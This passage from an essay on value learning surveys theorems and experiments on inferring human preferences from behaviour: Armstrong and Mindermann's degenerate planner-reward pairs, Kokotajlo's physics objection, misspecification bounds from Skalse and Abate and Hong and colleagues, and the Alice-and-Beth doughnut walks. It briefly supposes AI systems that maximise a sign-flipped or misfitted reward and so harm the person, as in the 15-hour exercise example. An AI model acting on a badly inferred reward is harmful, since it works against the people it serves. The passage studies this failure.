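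The degenerate pairs come very close to that limit. The greedy reward function runs the policy program on the current situation and returns 1 if the output matches the action in question, and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner needs about one more line, to pick the action with the highest reward. The indifferent pair uses the policy program as its planner and a reward function that always returns 0. The anti-greedy pair adds a minus sign to the greedy reward function and another to the greedy planner.

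In the formal version, C is a number of bits large enough to cover any one of these steps: joining two programs, writing the greedy planner, writing the zero reward, or inserting the minus signs. Each degenerate pair is then at most 4C bits longer than the policy. The NeurIPS reviewer who knew of the earlier theorem complained that Armstrong and Mindermann put no upper limit on C. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so even if C is only 10 bits, the 40-bit allowance permits about a trillion times as many programs as there are at the policy's length. The degenerate pairs are near the bottom of the range, but a great many other pairs could be there too.

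The sensible model and its negated twin also differ in length by no more than the minus signs, and this would hold even if the sensible model were the shortest of all. A strict application of Occam's razor would still pick one of the two, since one might be a few bits shorter, but which one is shorter would depend on the notation. Many engineers describe a task by a total to be minimised, and in a language built for them the negated model might be shorter. An AI that then tried to maximise the utilities in that model would work against the man because of a convention that had nothing to do with him.

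Machine-learning systems use *regularisation*, a family of penalties that favour simpler models during training, rather than searching for the shortest program. Rohin Shah, who introduced a republished essay by Armstrong on the subject, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every such penalty, but he took the proof as a sign that regularisation would fail too.

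### What remains a conjecture

The results so far show that the degenerate pairs are short, but not that the sensible model is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is much longer, and they support this with an informal argument and a theorem that depends on an unproved assumption.

The argument uses a table of shortfalls, which lists for each situation the immediate score of the action the person chooses minus the highest immediate score available. Under the greedy pair, the person always gets the highest score, so every entry is 0. Under the indifferent pair, every score is 0, so every entry is also 0. Under the anti-greedy pair, every entry is −1. Each of these tables takes one line of code to produce.

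The sensible model gives a much messier table. The entry might be 0 at seven in the evening, when nothing would relax him more than a whisky, and −2 at midnight, when he pours a third although he would rather be asleep. It might be −3 at six in the morning, when he gets up for work and would be more comfortable in bed. That last entry reflects planning ahead, which often means giving up something now, rather than a mistake. The table therefore mixes his errors with his foresight, and no short rule obviously captures how it varies between situations.

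The sensible model is enough to work out both the man's policy and this table, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that produces both. If there is no short way to compute the table from the policy, the sensible model must be substantially longer than the policy, and longer than the degenerate pairs as well. Armstrong later compared this to compressed files, where a file that unpacks into two unrelated pictures has to be larger than a file that unpacks into one of them.

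The argument then depends on whether there is a short route from the policy to the table. The NeurIPS reviewer at first called its absence a strong assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann had not justified, but was convinced by the explanation in their response. Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about human irrationality without any experiment on people. That objection has little force against the theorems, which hold for any policy, but it is relevant to the conjecture, which is about human minds.

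### Kokotajlo's reply from physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, replied on LessWrong in 2019 that the argument would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as a model of a person combines a planner with a reward function. Physics also has degenerate pairs, such as an empty void paired with a law that lists every later event, or initial conditions that already contain the whole list, paired with laws that do nothing. Each pair is only slightly longer than the shortest description of the events. Yet most people think Occam's razor can be used to find the real laws, at least in principle.

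He then described a possibility that the theorems leave open. The shortest program for the man's behaviour might itself run a sensible planner on a sensible reward function. In that case, the policy program in each degenerate pair would contain the sensible model plus some extra lines. The sensible model would then be the shortest, and every proved bound on the degenerate pairs would still be true.

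Kokotajlo thought that none of the arguments for the conjecture ruled this out. The sensible model is complicated, but so is the behaviour, and only their relative complexity matters. The model also determines things that the policy does not, such as which actions are mistakes, but that need not make it longer to describe. The laws of physics determine what would have happened under other conditions, which a list of events does not, and they may still be the shortest way to produce the list.

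Armstrong replied in the comments that physicists are trying to predict events, which corresponds to predicting what a person will do. Splitting the person's policy into wants and mistakes is a separate task that would remain even if every prediction came true. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* develops the contrast by imagining a rival to general relativity that makes exactly the same predictions. No data could settle which theory is right, but predicting events doesn't require knowing. Two models of the drinker, however, can make all the same predictions and still differ on whether to bring the bottle or take it away.

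Kokotajlo pointed out that physics does sometimes need the split, for example to answer whether a nuclear missile would have been launched if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. A "law" that merely lists what happened gives the absurd answer that posting the codes would have changed nothing. But another commenter noted that the history of the universe contains many examples of the same laws acting on different states, whereas an AI studying the drinker sees one policy and never sees a reward function. The AI cannot change what he wants while keeping his planner fixed and observe the result.

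Armstrong and Kokotajlo did not settle the conjecture. Armstrong argued from the table of shortfalls. Kokotajlo replied that this assumed the point in dispute, because if the sensible model is the shortest way to produce the behaviour, including the table adds almost no length. Armstrong agreed that a short route might exist, but thought the fact that nobody had found one was evidence against it. That evidence is weak, since presumably few people have looked for a short program that turns a complete human policy into a list of biases.

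They also disagreed about the negated twin. Kokotajlo argued that anyone can add two minus signs that cancel out to a theory in any field, and that Occam's razor still favours the original because it is simpler than the altered copy. This works when one version is clearly the original, but it is less reassuring for an AI that would do the opposite of what someone wants if it got the sign wrong.

Kokotajlo criticized the proof more than its conclusion. He suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient, partly because a better theory of the mind would probably not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. It might have many components, and people would then have to argue about which an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

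### Other measures of simplicity

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the sensible model is exceptionally short in some languages. One could design a language with a single command for "ordinary human psychology", but whoever wrote that command would already have decided which human actions are mistakes, which is what Occam's razor was meant to help us work out. Switching between general-purpose languages changes every length by at most the size of a program that translates between them. That hardly matters when two theories differ by thousands of pages, but the lengths of the short planner-reward pairs may differ by no more than the length of the translator.

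Another suggestion is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help. The indifferent pair runs the policy program once, so it is as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair is slower if its planner has to score every available action, because each score requires a fresh run of the policy program. With a hundred possible actions, it does about a hundred times the necessary work. But if the planner is allowed to inspect the reward function's code, it can detect a policy program in a thin wrapper, run that program directly and skip the scoring.

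Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function makes matters worse. If only the reward function has to be simple, this favours the indifferent pair, because no reward function is simpler than one that scores everything zero. If only the planner has to be simple, this favours the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three. But a hybrid that uses the greedy pair on weekdays and the indifferent pair at weekends could still meet that requirement, and there is no reason to expect a sensible model to be simpler than this hybrid.

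Some later proposals still rely on simplicity. *Finding Goals in the World Model* would have an AI work out a person's utility function from its predictions of what that person would do, on the view that people probably have fairly simple utility functions. Preferring simple utility functions can help to choose among candidates once something else has narrowed down the planner, but otherwise it favours a model in which the person wants nothing.

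### Evidence beyond what a person does

Asking the drinker what he wants does not show which model is right, because his answers are behaviour too. If he says every morning that he wishes he had stopped at one glass, the greedy pair gives him a reward of 1 for drinking and another 1 for saying he regrets it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe someone at a spelling contest who gets a letter wrong, calls himself an idiot and blushes. People watching can tell that he wanted to spell the word correctly only because they treat embarrassment as a sign of failure. The AI has to be given that rule, or one like it, as an assumption about what counts as a want.

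An AI might learn more by looking inside a person's head, because two people with the same policy can have different brains, and the theorems apply only to the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice, who holds a full house that loses only if Bob has four tens. Those cards are unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

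If Alice were a computer program, a reader could work out what she wants from her code, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. One version of the program estimates this chance from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Neurons have no such labels, so someone would have to establish what each pattern of activity in Alice's brain represents before inferring her wants from it, and that requires further assumptions.

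Even a complete and correctly labelled algorithm may not be enough to determine what an agent wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives the example of a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch again. That is the whole algorithm, and at least three reward functions fit it. The machine may want to press the first button, in which case the switch works like forced brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or it may always want to press whichever button it is pressing, in which case the switch changes what it enjoys.

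One reader objected that the machine is less like a human than a thermostat is, so nothing about human values follows from it. Another thought it has no values at all. The author replied that many human values, especially those people have not examined closely, are swayed in the same way by influences that may or may not matter. The machine is too simple to show that human brains are equally ambiguous, but it does show that someone can know everything about how a system works and still not know what it wants.

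### How people read one another

People nevertheless often judge correctly what others want. A commenter on Armstrong's essay thought that ordinary observations were enough to rule out the degenerate pairs. He had picked up a knife in his kitchen that morning and could have made a sandwich or stabbed himself, and he made a sandwich. A model with its signs reversed implies that he would rather have stabbed himself, and a reward of zero implies that he was indifferent, so he proposed discarding both.

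Armstrong agreed that a fact like this rules out those models. He also agreed that a couple of general statements, such as that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always the reverse, would rule out most of the pairs he had listed. But countless others remain, including many that are right about the knife but wrong about something else. He expected that anyone who kept adding facts until only a good model was left would have specified most of that model by hand. The commenter expected a moderate number of examples to be enough. Neither of them had a worked-out list to test.

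The sandwich is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the degenerate models all predict that the man will make it. They look implausible because we already believe that people who make sandwiches usually want to eat and do not want to be stabbed. That belief is so familiar that it is easy to mistake for part of the observation.

Armstrong and Mindermann attribute human success at this task to shared assumptions. People regularly call some of their own and other people's actions irrational, and they agree with each other far more often than chance would predict. They also sort emotions and biases into roughly the same categories. Psychologists call the capacity to attribute beliefs and wants to people a *theory of mind*. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong said that splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes is simple for anyone who has a human theory of mind and complex for anything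 that lacks one. People cannot switch theirs off, so the split always feels simple to them, and they underestimate how much code it would take to specify it.

This explains why the drinker's friends can dismiss all three degenerate pairs at once, but they could still be wrong about him. They may agree that he drinks out of loneliness only because they share the same assumptions, and people read each other less reliably when they have less in common. Still, shared assumptions make Occam's razor useful. Once an AI accepts that a person's shame usually marks a failure to get what he wanted, the simplest view is that shame means much the same thing on most other occasions, so the AI can apply what it learns from the spelling contest to the man's regrets at breakfast.

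## What happens when the assumed model of a person is false

An AI that is given an assumption about how wants lead to actions can start inferring what people want. If the assumption is false of those people, the AI's behavioural model is *misspecified*. The usual models, in which people choose the best option with some noise, are certainly false. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 research by Manu Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between records of real people and records generated from these models. Skalse and Abate expect any practical model to be wrong somewhere, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. An AI pursuing CEV therefore has to rely on models that are at best mostly accurate, and these may still lead it to badly wrong conclusions about what people want.

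### Biases that pass for goals

An early forum post about Friendly AI, *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*, considers searching for the simplest utility function that would make a mathematically perfect decision-maker behave as people do. But a perfect decision-maker makes no mistakes, so the utility function has to treat people's mistakes as things they want. An AI that adopted this function would pursue people's biases along with their goals.

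The post's next plan is to build every bias known to psychologists into the model of the decision-maker. The utility function fitted to a person's behaviour would then leave those biases out, and the post suggests that it might be good enough to use in CEV. But any bias missing from the model would still end up in the utility function, perhaps permanently. Another of the post's ideas is to pay a representative sample of people to perform tasks with simple, known goals, so that an AI could learn how people fall short of them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) similarly proposes training a system on behaviour from tasks with known rewards until it can infer rewards from behaviour directly. Learning from such tasks helps only if people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

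A small example shows how a bias can be mistaken for a goal. Every afternoon a man chooses between a snack now, worth 6 to him, and a benefit to his health later, worth 10. He halves the value of anything delayed, so he chooses as if the health benefit were worth 5. Under the noisy-choice rule with b = 1, he takes the snack with probability e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + e⁵), or 73%.

Suppose an AI knows b and the value of the snack but assumes that he has no such bias. It will infer that health is worth 5 to him, which predicts his choices exactly. More data only makes the AI more confident in the wrong number. The standard error of its estimate is about 0.23 after 100 afternoons and about 0.02 after 10,000. If the AI then chose for him, it would pick the snack every time and leave him 4 units a day worse off by his own values. Extrapolation would not correct this, because the AI's model doesn't include the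 halving. An AI with the right model could remove the halving when it worked out what he would want after clearer thought.

Changing the timing shows that the model is false. If both the snack and the health benefit will arrive next month, he halves the value of each, so he compares 3 with 5 and picks the snack only 12% of the time. The model without the bias still predicts that he will pick it 73% of the time.

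This test works because the AI is choosing between only two planners. In a third model, he has no bias and values a snack today at 6, a snack next month at 3, and health at 5. This model also predicts both the 73% and the 12%. It counts his impatience as part of what he wants, and these choices cannot show whether that is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

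An IRL program may also give no sign that its model of a person is false. The noisy-choice rule can fit almost any behaviour, so the program returns a definite reward function whether or not the person follows the rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that this reward function need not be the one the person has.

### Accurate predictions and mistaken wants

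Jacob Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains why predicting behaviour accurately does little to ensure that the inferred utilities are right. Machine-learning programs adjust a model until it predicts what they can observe, but nobody observes a utility function, so the quantity labelled "utility" in the model may not be what the person wants. In his example, a program infers what shoppers want from the drinks they buy, without knowing the weather. People prefer cold drinks on warm days. The program might attribute that preference to another recorded variable that correlates with warm weather. It might also move the utilities of hot and cold drinks closer together and treat the remaining variation as noise.

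Unlike overfitting, in which a program mistakes chance patterns in a small sample for real ones, this error isn't fixed by more data. A straight line fitted to a curve stays wrong however much data there is, and the best line depends on which part of the curve the data come from. A capable AI would probably notice the bend and try other shapes, as one commenter argued, but only if the data showed a bend. In the snack example, the false model fits the afternoon choices perfectly, so those choices give no sign that it is false.

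Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways a false model of a person can mislead IRL. An AI may wrongly believe that a person could have done something, and infer from her not doing it that she wanted to avoid it. Rachel Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that such errors can be catastrophic. An AI may also be wrong about what a person knew. If a man walks to a café that has already closed, an AI that assumes he knew the opening hours might conclude that he wanted a walk.

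They also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and finishing brings a reward that the AI has to estimate. Finishing early is slightly better, so a rational person would do the work on the first day or never. Alice cares about the paper but waits until the ninth day. By the sixth day, an AI that assumed noisy but otherwise rational choice was very confident that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she did finish, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed her behaviour on all nine days to noise. An AI that allowed for her possibly giving too much weight to the present never became confident that she didn't care.

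Goals are harder still to infer from long plans. If a student works late for 99 nights to pass an exam on day 100, a model in which she simply enjoys working late is right on 99 of the 100 days, the numbers Steinhardt and Evans use for any boring task that leads to an important goal. A model in which she wants to pass the exam could be right on all 100 days, but if it wrongly predicts that she will rest on three of the evenings, it is right on only 97. An AI that selects models by accuracy will then choose the one with the wrong goal. If a short course later offers her the same qualification, the chosen model will predict that she ignores it and keeps working late.

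One could object that looking at behaviour in more detail would favour the right model. For example, the student works through past papers and skips chapters that are not on the syllabus, which makes more sense if she wants to pass. Steinhardt and Evans think this objection is reasonable but that the result is not guaranteed. They give the example of language modelling, where linguists' theories imply that sentences have a tree structure, yet programs that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than programs that used trees.

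The available records also tend to leave out the evidence that would help. A web service might log the course notes the student reads but not the exam or the internship she gets because of it. Most large datasets contain short glimpses of many people rather than long histories of a few. As Rohin Shah noted when he republished the article, this particular problem would disappear if the AI had a person's entire policy.

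Steinhardt suggests judging a model by how well it predicts behaviour in many different situations, including ones that have never happened. This would catch the error about the student, because the short course is one of those situations. But it would not always be enough. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone, perhaps because he is in denial about the danger. A model in which Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imaginary situations. Steinhardt and Evans still think an AI assisting Bob should not offer him cigarettes, and they conclude that predicting what people do is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning what they value.

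### How much harm a small error can do

The false model in the snack example left out a large bias. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even a model with only slight errors can lead to badly wrong conclusions about what people want.

They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are close to 0.5, where the rankings are roughly unrelated. The scale is useful because a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a share of what is at stake.

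For the noisy-choice rule, Skalse and Abate show that an error is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the rule predicts for someone with a slightly different reward function, as measured on their distance scale. Villin and colleagues prove a similar result about new environments. If one nearby reward function explains a person's behaviour in every environment, the rewards that their method infers will transfer about as well as the person's own behaviour does. The man with the snack fails this condition because he acts as if the snack were worth 6 when it is immediate and 3 when it is delayed.

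Many errors that look small are not harmless in this sense. Suppose one woman prefers coffee to tea by only 0.02 units, and another prefers tea to coffee by the same amount. With b = 1, they choose coffee about 50.5% and 49.5% of the time. A model that is wrong by one percentage point could lead us to infer the opposite of either woman's preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every behavioural model in which policies change continuously with rewards has this weakness.

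They acknowledge that the example is not very worrying by itself, since few people have such faint preferences overall. Excluding small reward functions does not solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that mostly cancel out through shaping and leave only a faint preference. But someone with that reward function also has little to lose from a mistake in the environment where the AI observed her.

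Errors about how people discount the future can be more serious. Suppose shaping adds 950 units of reward when a woman enters a situation and subtracts 1,000 one step later. If her discount factor γ is 0.95, the later loss is worth 950 when she enters, so the two cancel and her behaviour stays the same. If γ is 0.94, the loss is worth only 940, and entering the situation brings her an extra 10 units, which could easily outweigh everything else she wants. A smaller difference between the discount factors would produce the same gap if the amounts added and subtracted were large enough.

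Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment where actions make a difference, an AI with a slightly wrong discount factor γ cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 on their scale. Estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely, so an AI is unlikely to have exactly the right value.

The same is true if the AI is slightly wrong about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where someone who steps right is equally likely to land directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function could give 1 unit for each move. Another could give 2 units for each diagonal move and minus 1 for the direct one. Both give an average of 1 for stepping right, and if the signs are reversed for moves to the left, they predict the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid where nobody slips, the first favours going right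 and the second favours going left.

Suppose an AI watches two people with these reward functions on the slippery grid and wrongly believes that nobody slips. The two people behave identically, so the AI infers the same reward function for both. Their true reward functions are opposites, so the inferred one must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

These are worst-case results, and a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to prove them. An AI could do much better if it had good reason to exclude huge rewards that cancel out. The same kind of limit helps rewards transfer to nearby environments. Skalse and Abate suggest a similar restriction, but warn that it must not exclude what the person really wants.

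### When errors stay in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a negative result. They show that when actions lie on a continuous scale, for any record of choices, one can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose wants the AI gets badly wrong. This person has an extra pull towards exactly the actions in the record, which they consider too contrived to be likely in practice.

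Their main theorem limits the error under two conditions. One is that a single reward function fits the person best. The other, called strong log-concavity, concerns how the probability of an action changes as the candidate reward function changes. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. Under these conditions,

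average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error of the behavioural model.

The number c comes from the log-concavity condition and is larger when the fit worsens more sharply away from the best candidate. Halving the model's error also halves this upper limit on the squared error.

The log-concavity condition can fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give the example of a grid of nine squares on which going up from the centre is best if an unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An AI that sees someone go up cannot tell whether the reward is below 4 or above 6.

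Hong and colleagues tested the theorem on three simulated grids, each eight squares by four. A goal was worth 3 units and a closer stopping place 1, and each move had a 30% chance of going astray. The AI had to infer the value of the goal, a number between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of going astray, and others gave too much weight to immediate rewards. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew at most in proportion to the error in the assumed model of the person. They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, when the simulated players misjudged their engines or were still learning.

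They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate their combined play. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The AI had to infer the position of the landing pad, again a single number. Hong and colleagues started with a model of near-perfect play and mixed in more and more of the imitation, and the AI's estimate improved as they did so. Lawrence Chan and colleagues had found something similar in 2021, in experiments with many models of bias from psychology. False models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved.

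These experiments are encouraging, but they are far from inferring everything a person cares about. They had only one unknown number, so there were few ways for a bias to go unnoticed. The models also improved by moving straight towards the right answer, whereas a psychologist who corrects one bias may leave others in place.

In the theorem, the "error of the behavioural model" is the difference between the person's real choices and those the model predicts *given her true reward function*. In the snack example, health is truly worth 10, and with that value the model without the bias predicts that the man will take the snack 2% of the time. He actually takes it 73% of the time, so the model's error is large, and the theorem allows a large error in the inferred reward. But the AI does not know the true value. It sees only that its predictions are accurate after it has set health to 5. An AI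 therefore cannot use accurate predictions as evidence that its model's error is small enough for the theorem to rule out a large error in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate criticise both conditions, arguing that in most real problems many reward functions fit equally well, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity should hold. They also object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the difference between the numbers in the two reward functions. By that measure, the two women who barely care about coffee or tea are almost identical, although they rank the drinks in opposite orders.

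The two sets of theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues bound the average error when the data can single out one reward function and small numerical differences are treated as small errors. Skalse and Abate consider the worst error when almost any reward function is possible and only the ranking of policies matters. Estimating how much drivers dislike tolls for a navigation app is closer to Hong and colleagues' setting, but CEV is closer to Skalse and Abate's, since Yudkowsky pictured hundreds of drives and did not claim to know them all. Better behavioural models would probably still help, but nobody has shown how good they would have to be.

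### How optimisation makes errors costly

An AI that only copied people would not need to know what they want. In the snack example, the false model would be good enough for such an AI, because it predicts the man's afternoon choices perfectly. The error becomes harmful once the AI uses the inferred reward function to search for something better than what people already do, because that search includes situations unlike those it observed.

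Suppose that x hours of exercise a week are worth 10x − x² to a woman, so her best amount is five hours. An AI has only seen her exercise for between zero and two hours, and it fits a straight line to the value she places on exercise. The best-fitting line is about 8x + 0.67, which is never wrong by more than 0.67 in that range. If the AI can only adjust her schedule within that range, it chooses two hours, which is the best choice available. If it can rearrange her whole life to fit in up to 15 hours, it chooses 15. The line predicts a value of about 121, but the true value is −75.

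The AI has the same model in both cases and differs only in power. A search for the highest score tends to find options that the model overrates, and a more powerful AI can search more options. Hong and colleagues recognised this problem and bounded the error in the reward function, not the harm from acting on it. Some new environments greatly amplify small reward errors, so they could not bound the harm without knowing something about the new environment.

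An inferred model may be hard to check by its predictions for a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how far anyone can predict an agent in circumstances where nobody has observed it. The paper is about AI systems and makes strong assumptions in favour of prediction: the agent always chooses what it expects to be best, the observer can see how well each outcome scores, and the agent's beliefs about its actions are accurate in the environment where it was observed. Even under these assumptions, the observer may be unable to rule out any action in the new circumstances.

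Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty per cent of patients have a particular blood pressure. B helps all of these patients, and A helps half of them. Each treatment helps a third of the other 60%. Doctors then start giving every patient a second drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will the AI choose?

The evidence does not settle it, because nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment at their new blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit all the old data exactly. In one, B now helps 80% of patients and A helps 20%; in the other, B helps 40% and A helps 80%. The AI could have learned either model, and its past behaviour would be the same.

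The 40% of patients whose response is known give B a lead of 0.2. The other 60% could raise or lower that lead by up to 0.6, so B's overall lead is between −0.4 and 0.8. If 90% of patients had already been at the new level, with the same rates of success, B's lead would be between 0.35 and 0.55, and an observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this. Prediction is easier when the new situation was already common in the old data, and observing the agent in more environments can narrow the range.

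At the other extreme, suppose the agent learns that something in its environment has changed but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that its past behaviour then rules out nothing. Some information about the new situation can help but may not be enough. For example, the paper's method still cannot exclude either treatment if the observer knows only that the share of patients with a given blood-pressure level was 40% before and is 90% among the new patients.

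People are harder to predict than the agents in this analysis, because they make mistakes and nobody can see how they score each outcome. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that pursues a hidden goal related, but not identical, to the one the observer measures. If the two goals agree at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, the lower limit on B's lead falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the two goals are related, they again can't use past behaviour to predict what the agent will do.

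CEV partly specifies the changes an AI must imagine people going through, so the most pessimistic theorem does not directly apply. But hardly any recorded behaviour comes from people who have gone through these changes, so the AI would have to rely on assumptions about how people think and change.

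## Explanations of behaviour other than wanting the result

Under the noisy-choice rule, an AI can attribute a choice only to a want or to chance, so it records a regular mistake as a want. To avoid this, the AI needs a model of the person's planner that allows for other explanations.

Suppose a woman buys lunch at a doughnut store every day, although there is a vegetarian café across the road. She may like doughnuts best. Here are eight other explanations, each with an observation that would help distinguish it from the first.

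| Explanation | What the model adds | What she does | What would separate it from liking doughnuts best |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | The probabilities she gives to how things are | Avoids the café because she is sure it serves only soup | Show her the menu and see if she switches |
| Missing information | Her uncertainty, and what it costs her to find out | Stays with food she knows | Give her a free taste of the café's food |
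| Option she lacks or hasn't noticed | A list of the options she really has in mind | Never picks the café, whatever it charges | Point the café out, or make sure she can get a table |
| Limited foresight | The number of steps she plans ahead | Ignores how sleepy she will be at three o'clock | Spell out the later steps for her |
| Time inconsistency | Extra weight on whatever is immediate | Plans a salad for tomorrow, then buys doughnuts | Have her order a day ahead |
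| Limited attention | Which details enter her plan | Keeps buying after the price doubles | Read her the price aloud |
| Habit | A pull towards repeating what she did before | Keeps going for a while after the doughnuts get worse | Spoil the doughnuts, or move her office |
| Learning still under way | Estimates of what she likes that change with experience | Tries several places, then settles on one | Watch whether her choices settle, or let her try everything first |

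Each test changes one thing and assumes that her wants stay the same. The tests can only distinguish between explanations that the AI has considered. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, so whatever she does, some planner would make her behaviour compatible with her having hated every lunch she ate.

### Alice, Beth and the doughnut stores

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) combines several of these explanations in one program. The program describes a person by her utility function, her beliefs, the noise in her choices, how strongly she discounts delayed rewards, and her type. Her type specifies whether she discounts at all and, if so, whether she foresees her own impatience.

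In their model, an outcome d steps away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + k × d) of its full value, where k is the strength of the discounting. This *hyperbolic* curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. If k is 1 and a step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts as only $55, so she would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts as about $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as about $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. The constant discount factor γ of standard IRL never produces this reversal, because every day of delay removes the same share of the remaining value.

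The simulated diners that Armstrong and Mindermann discussed come from this work. They walk through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain, one near the start and one beside the shortest route to the café. Each restaurant gives some utility on arrival and some a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting at first but regretted afterwards.

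Suppose doughnuts are worth 6 on arrival and −4 one step later, and the café is worth 8 one step after arrival. The café is six steps away, and the doughnut store, beside the route, is four steps away. With k = 1, the café counts as 8 ÷ 8 = 1 at the start and the store counts as 6 ÷ 5 − 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.53, so Alice sets out for the café. When she reaches the store, its doughnuts count as 6 − 4 ÷ 2 = 4 and the café, two steps further on, counts as 8 ÷ 4 = 2, so she goes in and buys doughnuts.

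Evans and colleagues call Alice *naive* because she plans as if her future self will weigh things as she does now. Beth has the same wants and impatience, but she is *sophisticated*, meaning that she predicts her own choices correctly, so she knows that the short route ends in doughnuts. To her, a detour that reaches the café in eight steps is worth 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, and the nearer doughnut store, three steps away, is worth 6 ÷ 4 − 4 ÷ 5 = 0.7, so she takes the detour.

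In the program, the two types differ only in the delay the program uses when they imagine their next choice. It adds one step to the current delay for Alice and discounts accordingly, but resets the delay to zero for Beth, as it will be when she actually chooses.

Neither woman's walk looks sensible without time inconsistency. If Alice wanted doughnuts, she could have gone to a nearer store, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Her walk alone could not rule out very noisy choices. But if she was naive, she must have valued the café more than doughnuts, though not enough to resist them.

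If the noodle shop is closed that day and Beth may not know it, she could also have taken the detour to eat noodles. If she was confident that the shop was open, her walk is evidence that she likes noodles a lot, but if she thought it was closed, her walk is not evidence about whether she likes them. The AI therefore has to infer together what she believed and what she wanted.

In a third example, the same person takes three walks, on which she gets doughnuts twice and goes to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. But on that visit she took a detour like Beth's, and the program of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. This figure was higher when the program started with a lower prior probability of very noisy choices.

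### How people judged the same walks

Evans and colleagues then showed the walks to people. In one experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker knew all about the restaurants, and saw two earlier walks that suggested the walker preferred the café. They then rated four explanations on a scale of 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

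In another experiment, participants knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. The program could represent most of these explanations. One participant suggested that the walker "did not know there was a closer location". The three most likely kinds of explanation for each walk were the same for the participants and the program, and both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. Temptation ranked low in the program because it produces these exact routes only if the walker's utilities fall within a narrow range.

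Finally, 50 participants saw the three walks with two doughnut visits, and 54% of them thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the program's 0.59. This is their weakest result. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points either way, the 54% is consistent with an even split. A share of people also measures something different from one program's confidence, and the two could match by accident.

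The walkers in the experiments were invented, so the program did not infer any participant's own preferences. Its agreement with participants therefore shows that it interprets behaviour roughly as people do, not that either interprets it correctly. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard because people have practice at interpreting each other's behaviour in simple, familiar settings. They listed finding another standard as a priority for later work.

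### Beliefs and missing information

A person's wants can be easier to infer when they make decisions with incomplete information. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, where the aim is to infer how someone trades off two kinds of mistake.

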